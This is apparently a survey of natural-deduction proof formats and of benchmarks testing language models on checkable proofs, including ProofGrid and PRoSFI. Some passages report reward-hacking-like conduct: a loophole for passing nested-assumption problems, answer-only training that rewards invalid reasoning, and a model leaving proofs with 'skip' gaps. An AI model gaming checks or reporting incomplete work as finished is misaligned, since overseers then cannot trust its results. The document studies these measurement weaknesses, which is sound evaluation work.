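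Each node needs two checks. The syntax check tests whether the formulas fit the rule. It can run at any time because it uses only the node and its immediate inputs. The assumption check can run only after the inputs' assumption sets are known. In a proof by cases, for example, one of the two derivations must have the first case among its assumptions, and the other must have the second. If the writer put the full assumption set on every node, as in a sequent, the program could check all the nodes in parallel.

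Oswald and Rozek tried three versions of the parallel checker. The basic version works through the layers in order. A second version gives idle processors some syntax checks from later layers, and a third does all the syntax checks before starting the layers. They compared all three with a serial checker on artificial proofs, using up to nine processor cores.

The shape of the proof strongly affected which checker was fastest. On a single chain of inferences, the serial checker was fastest at every length, because each layer had only one node and the extra processors went unused. On 150 separate chains of 100 steps that joined at the end, the parallel versions were faster, and the one that used idle processors was the fastest. The parallel versions also clearly beat the serial checker on a balanced tree of roughly 65,000 nodes, but there the one that used idle processors was slower than the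 other two.

These tests covered only propositional logic and included no human-written proofs. Oswald and Rozek conjecture that the method would also work for statements about "all" and "some". The example proof would gain nothing from parallel checking, since only layer 0 has more than one node. Checking a single proof is already fast, so parallel checking is more useful for the large libraries of proofs that motivated their work.

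A graph clearly shows a human reader which formulas support which, but the reader has to follow the connections to find out which formulas depend on a given assumption. Printing the graph as a list also requires choosing an order. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) considers one reasonable goal, that as many steps as possible should use the line just before them, and proves that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every proof.

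### Converting between Lemmon and Fitch

A program can easily turn a Fitch proof into a Lemmon proof by going down the page and giving each line the merged assumption lists of the lines it cites, minus any assumption it discharges. Halvorson proves in a draft paper that this method always turns a correct Fitch proof into a correct Lemmon proof. The conversion loses some information about the layout, because two Fitch proofs that differ only in whether a line is inside a subproof it doesn't need produce the same Lemmon proof.

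The other direction looks just as easy, but Halvorson proves that some Lemmon proofs have no line-by-line Fitch counterpart. This is one of his two examples:

```
1     (1) P                     assumption
2     (2) Q                     assumption
1, 2  (3) P ∧ Q                 and, 1, 2
2     (4) P → (P ∧ Q)           conditional proof, 1, 3
      (5) Q → (P → (P ∧ Q))     conditional proof, 2, 4
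```

The writer assumes P first and also discharges it first. In a Fitch proof, Q's subproof would be inside P's and would have to close first. Swapping the first two lines fixes this.

In the other example, the writer assumes Q and then derives a line that depends only on P. A line-by-line Fitch version puts that line inside Q's subproof, so later lines can't cite it once the subproof closes, even though it doesn't depend on Q. Moving the line above the subproof solves this problem too.

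A more general approach is to unfold the proof into a tree, with a separate copy of a line for each use, and then write the tree out as a Fitch proof. In *From Gentzen to Jaskowski and Back*, Jan von Plato describes the second step as tricky because a tree only partly determines the order of its assumptions. He defines an algorithm for it that works alternately from the top and the bottom of the tree.

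Halvorson tried the unfolding method and found a proof on which it fails. The result of the conversion is:

```
1 | ∀x G(x)                      premise
  |-----------
2 |  | F(a)                      assumption
  |  |------
3 |  | G(a)                      from 1, with a for x
4 |  | ∀y G(y)                   generalisation, 3   (wrong)
5 |  | F(a) ∧ ∀y G(y)            and, 2, 4
6 | F(a) → (F(a) ∧ ∀y G(y))      conditional derivation, 2–5
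```

In the original Lemmon proof, line 4 depends only on line 1, which doesn't mention *a*, so the generalisation is allowed. Halvorson's Fitch system doesn't allow it, because the name may not occur in any open assumption and F(*a*) is still open at line 4. The only change needed is to use a fresh name on line 3, writing G(*b*).

This example also undermines part of Halvorson's result about the easy direction. The draft states that a Fitch proof is correct if and only if its Lemmon version is, but here the Fitch proof breaks its rules and still converts back to the correct Lemmon proof. The half described above still holds: a correct Fitch proof gives a correct Lemmon proof.

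Halvorson argues that a Fitch system must state the restriction in terms of scope, because a Fitch line doesn't record what it depends on. The written line doesn't, but a program can compute the exact dependencies from the citations, as his own conversion does, and apply the restriction only to those, as Carnap does. The proof above would pass unchanged under that version of the rule.

Halvorson conjectures that unfolding with fresh names works for every correct Lemmon proof. He also asks whether reordering the lines is always enough to allow a line-by-line conversion, and whether a conversion ever has to duplicate a line. Unfolding can make a proof exponentially longer in the worst case, although neither of his two examples got longer.

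Halvorson's tests suggest that the difficult cases are rare. Of 16 student proofs copied from photographs, 14 were well formed, and all 14 converted line by line. That is a small sample of classroom exercises, and a model's proofs might be less tidy. Converting proofs to Fitch and back was a weak test, since two faulty Fitch proofs, each with a premise inside a subproof, converted back to exactly the original Lemmon proofs. Halvorson noticed the first only by looking at the printed output, and then added a separate check of the Fitch rules.

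### Structured proofs and tactic scripts

Some proof assistants have languages with blocks much like Fitch's subproofs. In Isar, the structured language of Isabelle, the example can look like this:

```
theorem
  assumes h1: "P ⟶ Q" and h2: "Q ⟶ R"
  shows "P ⟶ R"
proof
  assume p: "P"
  from h1 p have q: "Q" by (rule mp)
  from h2 q show "R" by (rule mp)
qed
```

The block between "proof" and "qed" marks the scope of the assumption. The labels p and q replace line numbers, and later steps outside the block can't use them. To check a step, the program looks up the named facts in the current context. A reader sees the assumption, the intermediate result and the end of the block, much as in a Fitch proof. NDL works similarly.

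Lean users often write proofs as a series of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. With the same two premises, h1 and h2, a tactic script for the example is:

```
intro hP
apply h2
apply h1
exact hP
```

The first command assumes P, which leaves R to prove. The second uses Q → R to reduce the goal to Q, and the third uses P → Q to reduce it to P. The last uses the assumption to prove P. The script is correct, but none of these goals appears in it, so a reader has to reconstruct them or run Lean to see them.

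Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that such a script records a search for a proof and doesn't explain why the theorem holds. It can show which lemmas the argument mainly relies on and where the cases split, but the overall structure is spread across procedural commands. Lean builds a complete proof object from the script, but they compare that object to compiled machine code and observe that even experienced users seldom read it.

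Miranda-Perea and colleagues favour working backwards more. They define tactics as precise operations on a list of goals and report that the resulting proofs are equivalent to ordinary ones. They think this procedure captures usual mathematical reasoning, whereas building a sequent proof forwards from its hypotheses feels unnatural. They and Arkoudas and Batzoglou could both be right, because they are concerned with how a student finds a proof, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou with how someone else reads it.

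Arkoudas and Batzoglou also make two concessions. They accept that tactic scripts are familiar and perfectly functional for people who work in Lean, and that systems of this kind increasingly support structured proofs, comments and local lemmas. The example can be rewritten in Lean with its intermediate results in view:

```
intro hP
have hQ : Q := h1 hP
have hR : R := h2 hQ
exact hR
```

This version reads forwards and states both Q and R. The objection is therefore to a style of writing proofs that Lean doesn't require. It is also a judgement about readability from researchers who favour a different language, and no reading experiment supports it.

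A single step in a structured proof can still hide many inferences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that one call to nlinarith, a Lean tactic for inequalities, may stand for many thousands of basic inferences. If a writer uses nlinarith to justify a "have" line, the reader can see what the line claims and which assumptions are in scope, but not why the claim follows.

### What Fitch's layout adds

All these formats support conditional proof, proof by cases and proof by contradiction, and a program can work out which assumptions a line depends on in any of them. A developer who only needs to know whether the final conclusion has been proved could use any of these formats. For that purpose, sequents are probably the simplest to check and Lemmon's lists the most compact.

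Nested blocks show which lines fall under an assumption without any calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Fitch's layout and says that subproofs take a bit more work to pick out in other presentations. Blocks also let a checker catch an assumption used outside its subproof at the line that uses it, which helps show where a model's reasoning went wrong. However, the writer has to close the most recently opened subproof first and put each line where later lines can cite it.

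Isar, NDL and structured Lean share these advantages. Fitch's version differs mainly in its numbered lines, its vertical bars and its requirement to cite a rule for every step. Because a program can convert Fitch proofs to Lemmon's lists automatically, a model could write a Fitch proof and an auditing program could print beside each line the exact assumptions it depends on.

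## Tests of models writing proofs with subproofs

A model can use Fitch's layout only if it can open and close subproofs correctly. Researchers first tested this with short proofs in English, and later with proofs in formal languages, which a program can check.

### Subproofs in English, 2023

In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested four models on generated logic problems in simple English. A test problem is "out of distribution" (OOD) if it differs in some way from the worked examples in the prompt. For instance, the researchers could leave proof by cases out of the examples and then set a problem that required it.

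The models could combine familiar rules into proofs of a new shape, but they had trouble with proofs longer than the examples. Subproofs were harder, and the models needed an explicit demonstration to produce one, both for proof by cases and for proof by contradiction.

This might mean that the models couldn't reason from a supposition, or only that nothing in the prompt suggested making one. The second explanation seems more likely, since the models wrote subproofs after seeing a few demonstrations. Those models are now several generations old.

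These problems also have the weakness that the model may find a different proof from the one the generator built, because it sees only the premises and conclusion. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, measured how much this matters in several datasets. In one of them, FLD×2, problems labelled as five steps deep had only about two steps that every proof had to include. The rules in their audit leave out subproofs. Allowing subproofs would add possible proofs, so any step that was already optional would stay optional. But the audit can't show how many problems require a subproof, and a problem built from a proof by cases may have a solution without cases.

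### ProofGrid's basic problems

Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed NDL, the small proof language described earlier, for a benchmark called ProofGrid. ProofGrid has 15 tasks, some of which involve checking proofs rather than writing them. The scores below come from 24 models they tested between April 2025 and March 2026, all since replaced by newer ones.

The basic writing task has 400 problems. A program generated random formulas as premises and a goal, and a solver kept only problems in which the premises are consistent, the goal follows from them, and every premise is necessary. This method doesn't start from a proof, so the problems have no potentially misleading depth labels.

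In half of the problems, the program then joined the premises with "and", made them the left side of a conditional, and set the conditional as the goal. This left these problems with no premises. Only a few NDL rules work without premises, so a proof can hardly start until the writer opens a subproof and assumes the left side. The task therefore tests subproofs fairly directly.

The problems are small. Three quarters have at most three sentence letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false. For 90% of the problems, at least one model found a correct proof of 36 lines or fewer.

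One of the problems has four premises and the goal "A and C". The usual solution, redrawn here as a Fitch proof, is:

```
 1 | (B ↔ C) → (C ∧ (B ∨ ¬A))    premise
 2 | B → A                       premise
 3 | A → ¬(B → ¬C)               premise
 4 | (A → B) ∧ (¬C ∨ A)          premise
   |--------------------------
 5 |  | ¬A                       assumption
   |  |----
 6 |  | ¬B                       modus tollens, 2, 5
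 7 |  | ¬C ∨ A                   right half of 4
 8 |  | ¬C                       other case ruled out, 7, 5
 9 |  | B ↔ C                    both false, 6, 8
10 |  | C ∧ (B ∨ ¬A)             modus ponens, 1, 9
11 |  | C                        left half of 10
12 |  | ⊥                        contradiction, 8, 11
13 | A                           proof by contradiction, 5–12
14 | ¬(B → ¬C)                   modus ponens, 3, 13
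15 | C                           negated conditional, 14
16 | A ∧ C                       and, 13, 15
```

The double arrow means "if and only if", and modus tollens is the rule that "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". The hardest part is seeing that A needs a proof by contradiction. Once A is available at the outer level, the rest is short.

Each model received a description of NDL and several worked examples, and had to return a proof and an explanation of its strategy. It had one attempt, with no tools and no feedback from the checker. Because the prompt explains how to open a subproof, the results show how well the models use subproofs once they know the notation. The 2023 experiment tested whether models would open subproofs without being told, which these results can't show.

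### Strict and tolerant scores

Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored every proof twice, once strictly and once with the tolerant checker described earlier, which overlooks minor errors. The table gives results for eight of the models on the 400 basic problems. Each date is when the researchers began running that model, and the last runs were in March 2026.

| Model | Runs began | Strict | Tolerant | Gain in points |
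|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 93% | 99% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 92% | 99% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 78% | 97% | 19 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62% | 92% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 21% | 60% | 39 |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 10% | 15% | 5 |

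The tolerant checker raised scores by an average of 19 points across all 24 models. Models in the middle of the range gained most, since they often wrote workable proofs with small mistakes. The weakest and strongest models gained least. Most of GPT-4o's proofs had faults too serious to repair, and most of Claude Opus 4.5's needed no repair.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 22 points higher than GPT-5 under strict scoring but only 6 points higher under tolerant scoring. It had improved somewhat at finding proofs and much more at writing them down correctly.

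The tolerant checker can repair punctuation by adding or removing semicolons, replacing square brackets with round ones and inserting a missing pair of braces. It also corrects a common confusion between stating the result of a step and naming that result.

Other repairs concern the logic of a step. The checker treats "not not P" as P and ignores the order of the two halves of an "and" or "or" statement. It also accepts the rule for taking the left half of an "and" statement where the model should have used the rule for the right half. It rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow from what is available at that point, or a rule applied to entirely the wrong kind of formula.

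The amount of repair varied widely between models. Hermes 4, an open model, needed 2,770 repairs over its 400 proofs, or nearly seven per proof, while Claude Opus 4.5 needed 41 in total.

### Whether to trust a repaired proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that strict scoring mixes two abilities, finding an argument and expressing it in an unfamiliar language. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained in clear English a correct strategy for a long conditional problem, but its formal proof failed almost at once. The proof gave the left half of "p and q and r" as "p and q", but NDL parses the expression as "p and (q and r)", so the left half is p. The strict checker rejected the proof for this error, although the researchers judged the underlying reasoning impeccable. They designed the tolerant checker to overlook such errors while preserving soundness, so a pass still means that the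 conclusion follows from the premises.

The small errors should be taken seriously because NDL's braces and semicolons resemble those in programming languages that the models have seen in huge quantities, and the prompt states the rules and gives examples. DeepSeek R1 still took the left half of "A and C" and called it C, which suggests that it had learned roughly what the rule is for without learning how to apply it.

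Repairs are a bigger problem for an audit, because they can change the scope of an assumption. Suppose that a model wrote the proof of Hobbes's argument without braces:

```
assume P
  Q BY mp on premise-1, P;
  R BY mp on premise-2, Q
```

If a repair puts both steps inside the subproof, the proof yields P → R and passes. If it puts only the first step inside, the subproof yields P → Q, and the second step fails because Q is no longer available. The indentation makes the first reading more natural, but the text allows both, so a program meant to check each assumption's scope would be choosing that scope itself.

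The tolerant score is also an imperfect measure of planning, and it can be too low because the checker doesn't repair every harmless slip. In one proof by cases, a DeepSeek model derived the goal in the first case and a contradiction in the second. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one more step would have completed the proof, but the checker rejected the incomplete proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou decided that supplying the missing step would amount to writing part of the proof.

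Some failed proofs were based on English strategies that were wrong or nearly empty. One of DeepSeek V3's strategies was two long sentences that amounted to little more than "proof by contradiction". The researchers didn't measure how often the strategies were sound, because that would have meant reading them all or using another model as a judge.

An auditor could keep most of the benefit of repairs without accepting hidden changes if the program printed the repaired proof, ran the strict checker on it and listed every change. A person could then see whether the changes affected only punctuation or also moved the boundary of a subproof. The released ProofGrid results already record the repairs made to individual proofs, so the list would be easy to produce.

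### The first error in a failed proof

When a proof fails even the tolerant check, ProofGrid classifies its first remaining error as one of six types. The last column of this table is an assessment of whether each type of error could involve the scope or discharge of an assumption.

| Type | Example | Possible scope or discharge mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | a subproof that contains only a comment | yes, if the boundaries of a subproof are unclear |
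| Formula not in the assumption base | using A when A isn't available | yes |
| Malformed rule application | applying modus tollens to B → A and ¬B | unlikely |
| Malformed assumption | assuming "A_and_B", a name with no formula attached | it is a mistake in opening a subproof |
| Wrong conclusion | a step that yields something other than its stated result | yes, if the writer expects R from a subproof that returns P → R |
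| Undefined name | citing "premise-1" in a problem without premises | yes, if the name was defined in a closed subproof |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the second type of error the most properly logical. It includes both leaked assumptions and formulas that the model never derived, so a count of these errors does not measure scope mistakes alone.

GPT-5's attempt at the problem shown above illustrates the difficulty. According to its explanation, it first assumed B, derived A under that assumption and proved "if B then C". It then needed A at the outer level and tried a proof by cases from "not C or A". In the "not C" case it stated A without deriving it, and the checker reported that A was not in the assumption base. The error message doesn't show whether GPT-5 was relying on the A it had derived under B, in a subproof that had closed, or stated A just because the proof needed it.

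The released result files could narrow this down because they record which formula was missing. A researcher could search for that formula earlier in each failed proof. If it never appeared, the model didn't reuse a line from a closed subproof. If it appeared only inside a closed subproof, the model probably reused it from there.

Another limitation is that the classification stops at the first error, so a proof with a syntax error on line 3 and a leaked assumption on line 20 counts only as a syntax error. The researchers looked at some failed proofs and found that many, especially from weaker models, contained both syntactic and logical mistakes.

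Within those limits, syntax errors made up a minority of first errors for most models, and Claude Opus 4.5 made none. Stronger models tended to fail on logical steps. However, a model with a tolerant score of 99% fails on only about four of the 400 problems, which is far too few to show what kind of mistake it typically makes.

### Longer proofs

The next division has 200 problems about faulty circuits. The premises describe how each gate behaves if it is working normally. They also give the circuit's output as false, although the inputs should make it true. The model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty, and a natural way is to assume that all of them work and derive a contradiction. The typical problem has 10 premises and 18 sentence letters.

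Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% under tolerant checking and 44% under strict checking. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and 12%, and GPT-5.1 scored 82% and 3%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best strict score on the basic problems, scored only 14% and 10%.

These results separate command of the notation from the ability to find a proof more clearly than the basic problems do. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest repairable errors of any model, about 4 per 100 lines, so poor command of the notation doesn't explain its low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 6 per 100 lines. If those errors had been spread at random, only about 1 in 20 of its 50-line proofs would have been free of them. Gemini's strict score was much higher than that, so its errors probably clustered in certain proofs, as would happen if it sometimes misread a rule and repeated the mistake.

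All 200 problems follow the same template, so a model that finds the general method can reuse it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge this but point out that most models didn't find the method. Some left gaps in their proofs instead. Half of DeepSeek V3's proofs had comments with words such as "skip", "omit" or "skeleton".

A third division replaces NDL's rules with a single form of inference, "p from p₁, …, pₙ". The writer cites up to five available formulas, and a solver checks whether p follows from them. Subproofs work as before. Having only one form of inference removes most opportunities for clerical error, so the strict and tolerant scores are close. On 300 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% under strict scoring and 72% under tolerant scoring, GPT-5.2 scored 49% and 53%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 41% and 44%.

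Models still had difficulty finding the argument. In one family of problems, the premises encode a network of connections between two groups of points. Each point on the left needs at least half of its connections switched on, while each point on the right allows at most half, and these requirements can't both be met. Counting the connections reveals the conflict, but the premises are many small formulas that contain no numbers. Every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems in this family. GPT-5.2 claimed that one of the set's 300 conclusions didn't follow and offered a counterexample, although all 300 do.

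Only 15 of the problems seem designed to need deep nesting. They are known as De Bruijn formulas. The version with three letters, where q stands for "A₁ and A₂ and A₃", is:

((A₁ ↔ A₂) → q) ∧ ((A₂ ↔ A₃) → q) ∧ ((A₃ ↔ A₁) → q) → q

The formula is always true because, with only two truth values, at least two of the three letters must match, and any match gives q. The same argument works for a ring of any odd number of letters. A detailed proof goes through the letters one by one and can build up what Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe as long staircases of assumptions.

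Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 proved all 15. Grok 4 proved 87%, Claude Opus 4.5 80%, GPT-5.1 53% and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. This looks like good evidence that the best models can manage nested scopes, but the solver allows a shortcut. A model can assume the whole left side as one formula, p, and write:

```
assume p {
  q from p
}
```

The step cites one available formula, and q follows from it, so the proof satisfies the stated rules however long the formula is. The limit of five citations doesn't help, because the problem has already joined all the conditions into one formula. Arkoudas and Batzoglou noticed a related loophole, in which a model joins the premises itself, and reported no attempts to use it. They suggest closing it by also limiting the number of joined parts. Without such a limit, or a look at the proofs themselves, a perfect score on these problems doesn't show that a model kept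 track of nested assumptions.

ProofGrid also tests whether models can work inside subproofs that someone else has opened. In its gap-filling task, the model has to supply the missing passages of a proof. This was usually no easier than writing a whole proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tolerant score was 19 points lower than on the basic writing task, and Grok 4's fell from 85% to 69%. A model that writes its own proof can choose which assumptions to make and when to discharge them, but in gap-filling it has to work out why the existing assumptions are there.

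A harder version has 50 proofs, with medians of 399 lines and 45 gaps per proof. GPT-5.4, which wasn't among the 24 main models, scored 51% under both the strict and tolerant checkers, so its remaining failures were not the small errors that the tolerant checker was designed to accept. GPT-5.2 scored 31% under strict checking and 35% under tolerant checking, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed no proofs correctly. With only 50 problems, these percentages are rough.

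### The same problems without subproofs

A Hilbert system, named after the mathematician David Hilbert, is the kind of axiomatic logic that Jaśkowski and Gentzen were reacting against. It has no subproofs. Every line is a premise, an instance of an axiom or the result of modus ponens. A Hilbert proof of Hobbes's argument, adapted from an example in Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, is:

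```
1  (Q → R) → (P → (Q → R))               axiom
2  Q → R                                 premise
3  P → (Q → R)                           modus ponens, 1, 2
4  (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))   axiom
5  (P → Q) → (P → R)                     modus ponens, 4, 3
6  P → Q                                 premise
7  P → R                                 modus ponens, 5, 6
```

The Fitch version assumes P once and then reasons about Q and R directly. This version never assumes P, so the writer has to keep "if P" in the formulas.

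ProofGrid includes 200 proof-writing problems of this kind. Most come from the same source as the basic problems and are shorter on average. Even so, tolerant scores were 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas all three had scored at least 98% on the basic problems.

One problem is to prove A → ¬¬A. With subproofs this takes five lines: assume A, assume ¬A, note the contradiction, close the inner subproof with ¬¬A, and close the outer one with A → ¬¬A. Of the ten leading models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared on this formula, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 found a Hilbert proof, in 9 and 25 steps respectively.

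The lack of subproofs can't be the only cause of the lower scores. The Hilbert system also has only one rule and three axioms, and the researchers had to rewrite every "and" and "or" using "not" and "if", which makes formulas longer. A fairer comparison would keep NDL's other rules and remove only the temporary assumption.

Xia and colleagues chose a Hilbert system because they expected its small set of rules to be easier for a language model to learn. They trained Llama 8B, a small open model, on 9,000 generated proofs. It then solved 98% of new problems whose generated proofs were seven levels deep, while GPT-4o, a much larger model given only a few examples in its prompt, solved 70%.

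GPT-4o scored 70% on Xia and colleagues' problems but only 2% on ProofGrid's Hilbert problems, and much of the difference is probably due to how the problems were made. Xia and colleagues used only "if … then" formulas. Their generator starts from a goal, chooses formulas that would yield it by modus ponens, and can turn any formula it hasn't proved into a premise. Many of the resulting proofs may need little more than modus ponens on the given premises. The seven levels describe the proof the generator built, and Juran and colleagues showed that such a label can far exceed what a problem requires.

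There is little practical reason to make a model write Hilbert proofs directly. The deduction theorem guarantees that if B has a Hilbert proof from the premise A, then "if A then B" has a Hilbert proof without that premise. The theorem's proof gives a mechanical way to convert the first proof into the second, so a model could write subproofs and a short program could translate them into Hilbert proofs, which have no subproofs.

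## Systems that make a model write its steps in a checkable form

In ProofGrid, a model receives a set of formulas and must write a formal proof. Other researchers have tried tasks closer to everyday use, in which the model solves a problem and writes its steps in a form that a program or a second model can check. Most of their formats are flat lists of steps, which can't show that a step holds only under an assumption.

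### Two early systems

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a format called Natural Program. The model first lists the facts in the question, with numbers, and then names the facts and earlier steps that each new step uses. A short rainfall problem, adapted from theirs, looks like this:

```
#1  March had 0.81 inches of rain.
#2  April had 0.35 inches less than March.
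#3  How much rain did April have?
#4  (by #1, #2)  0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches
```

ChatGPT wrote the steps and checked them. For each check, its input was only one step and the statements that step cited, and it had to answer yes or no.

The test used six datasets, with equal numbers of valid and faulty solutions. When ChatGPT reviewed a whole solution at once, it accepted 97% of the valid solutions but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 52%. When it checked each step separately, seeing only the statements that step cited, it accepted 85% and caught 54%, for an average of 69%. Much of the improvement came from hiding the uncited statements, since step-by-step checking with every earlier statement in view averaged only 57%.

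Discarding solutions that failed these checks made the final answers slightly less accurate, partly because some correct answers came with faulty steps. In the rainfall problem, ChatGPT reached 0.46 inches but cited only #2, and the check rejected the step.

Natural Program is a flat list of steps, and a solution counts as valid only if every step follows from the question and earlier steps. A proof by contradiction might start with "Suppose n is odd", which doesn't follow from anything, so a strict checker would reject the proof at its first line. A lenient checker would accept the line, but every later step could then cite it, because the format has no way to end a supposition.

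*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, which uses a theorem prover instead of the model to check inferences. The model can switch between ordinary English and marked formal blocks. When it opens a block for an inference, a prover called Peano works out which conclusions follow in one step from what the model has already formalized, and the software restricts the model's next words to those conclusions. Every inference inside a block is therefore valid, though it may be unhelpful.

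Three of the model's six actions declare objects, properties and relations. The other three state an axiom, set the goal and make an inference. With the guide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly on true-or-false puzzles about made-up categories. On another set, ProofWriter, their scores rose from roughly chance to 80%. LLaMA 13B, a smaller model, improved on some puzzles but did worse on ProofWriter, where it often formalized the problem inconsistently, for example by giving one relation two different names.

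Such mistakes usually left the model unable to prove anything. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had dropped a "not" when formalizing a sentence. When no further inference was available, guided models usually answered that they couldn't determine the result, whereas unguided models tended to present a guess as a conclusion.

LogicGuide has no temporary assumptions either. An axiom stays in force until the end because none of the six actions withdraws it. If the model wrote "P" as an axiom only to explore its consequences, it would have added a premise to the problem. The guide would allow this because it checks only that an axiom is well formed.

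Poesia and colleagues also used the certificates for training. They had LLaMA 13B solve puzzles and then fine-tuned it on its own successful solutions. Training on every unguided solution with the right answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy, since a model can guess a true-or-false answer and support it with invalid reasoning. With the guide, training on all solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Training only on solutions whose answers the prover certified raised it to as much as 86%.

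### PRoSFI and rewards for verified steps

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces PRoSFI, a reinforcement learning method that checks a model's reasoning steps and scores them along with its final answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers often score only the final answer, so training can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

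The model first reasons in ordinary language. It then writes a summary as a list of records, each with four fields: an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion in formal notation, and the name of a rule. One of the paper's examples asks whether it's true that Hattie does not gain community respect. With shortened names, the relevant premises and the trained model's records are:

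```
h1  StandsUp(Hattie) → Respected(Hattie)
h3  Courage(Hattie)
h4  for every x, Courage(x) → StandsUp(x)

id            depends on  conclusion            rule
s1            h3, h4      StandsUp(Hattie)      instantiation + modus ponens
h_goal_false  h1, s1      ¬¬Respected(Hattie)   modus ponens
```

The last record has to match one of the answer options, here the option that the statement is false. The problem supplies the premises and options in formal notation, so the model can't change what it has to prove without detection.

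A program turns each record into a separate problem, checking whether the conclusion follows from the listed dependencies, and passes it to an automatic prover, such as Z3, or to Lean's automated tactics. Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps the problems small and stops the model from jumping from a long list of premises to the answer.

This check is looser than a Fitch checker's. The first record above combines two rules in one step. The second lists modus ponens as its rule, but modus ponens yields "Hattie is respected", and the double negation needs another step. Both records pass because their conclusions follow from their dependencies. The rule name doesn't affect the reward, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the name.

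The reward has four levels:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the format is correct but the answer is wrong
- 0 for anything else

A right answer with one bad step earns less than a third of the full reward. The prover runs only after the model has finished writing.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 769 logic problems. They compared PRoSFI with a reward for the final answer alone and with a version in which the model had to write full Lean proofs. The table shows results on 64 hard problems and 128 even harder ones, with 16 attempts at each. "Valid" is the share of attempts with a right answer and reasoning that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged valid.

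| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: valid | Extra: right answer | Extra: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answer only | 91% | 22% | 87% | 12% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92% | 33% | 83% | 10% |
| PRoSFI | 93% | 76% | 92% | 56% |

Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard problems correctly, and 9% of its attempts were valid. Rewarding only the answer nearly doubled its accuracy but left most of its reasoning faulty. In one attempt, it treated "not self-centered" as the same as "selfless", which the premises didn't support. PRoSFI kept the accuracy and removed many of these shortcuts.

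The model trained to write Lean proofs earned the full reward on only 14% of its attempts at the hard problems and 4% at the extra problems, and the proofs that worked were often a single call to an automated tactic. The researchers attribute these results to the model's small size. Much larger models can now write long Lean proofs, so the argument for simple records applies mainly to small, cheap models.

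The validity scores depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found it accurate but slightly too strict with PRoSFI. Of the ten PRoSFI attempts in that check, five contained an invalid deduction, more than expected from the table. Ten attempts are too few either to overturn the result or to establish that the judge is reliable.

The prover also receives only the records. The ordinary-language reasoning before them can contain a step that is missing from the records, so an attempt can earn full reward even if its prose is flawed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the reward tracks the judge's verdicts much better than answer correctness does.

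### Suppositions without subproofs

PRoSFI's records have no field for opening or discharging an assumption, so they also form a flat list of steps. Even so, Chen and colleagues also trained a model on puzzles that people solve by supposing something and looking for a contradiction. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. On puzzles with eight people, more than in its training puzzles, the PRoSFI model gave the right answer 97% of the time, and 81% of its attempts were valid. With a reward for the answer alone, the figures were 94% and 48%.

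One of the paper's puzzles shows how a flat list can cope. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Let Z mean "Zoey is a knight" and O mean "Oliver is a knight". Each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true, so the premises are:

```
h1  Z ↔ ¬O
h2  O ↔ (O ↔ ¬Z)
```

A person might suppose that Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, as Zoey says. Oliver's statement compares two false claims, that he is a knight and that Zoey is a knave, so it is true. But a knave can't say anything true, so Zoey must be a knave. In a Fitch proof, all of this except the conclusion would be in a subproof that assumes Z. A model could express the same argument in PRoSFI's records as follows:

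| Identifier | Depends on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | h1 | Z → ¬O |
| s2 | s1 | Z → (O ↔ ¬Z) |
| s3 | h2, s1, s2 | ¬Z |
| s4 | h1, s3 | O |

The formulas now include the supposition as "if Z", much as they would in a Hilbert proof. Every record follows from the premises alone, so none can depend on a supposition it doesn't include. But this is repetitive, because with three suppositions open at once, every record would have to include all three.

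The automatic prover also accepts a much shorter list. Since ¬Z follows from h2 alone, whichever kind of person Oliver is, the model can state it in a single record. That list is valid but leaves out the reasoning a reader would want to see. Adding subproofs to the format wouldn't prevent this, because the model could still skip them. Designers would also have to limit how much a single step may prove, as Fitch's rules do.

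Adding one kind of record that opens an assumption and another that discharges it would allow real subproofs. The program would then also have to test whether each dependency is accessible, which takes far less work than calling a prover.

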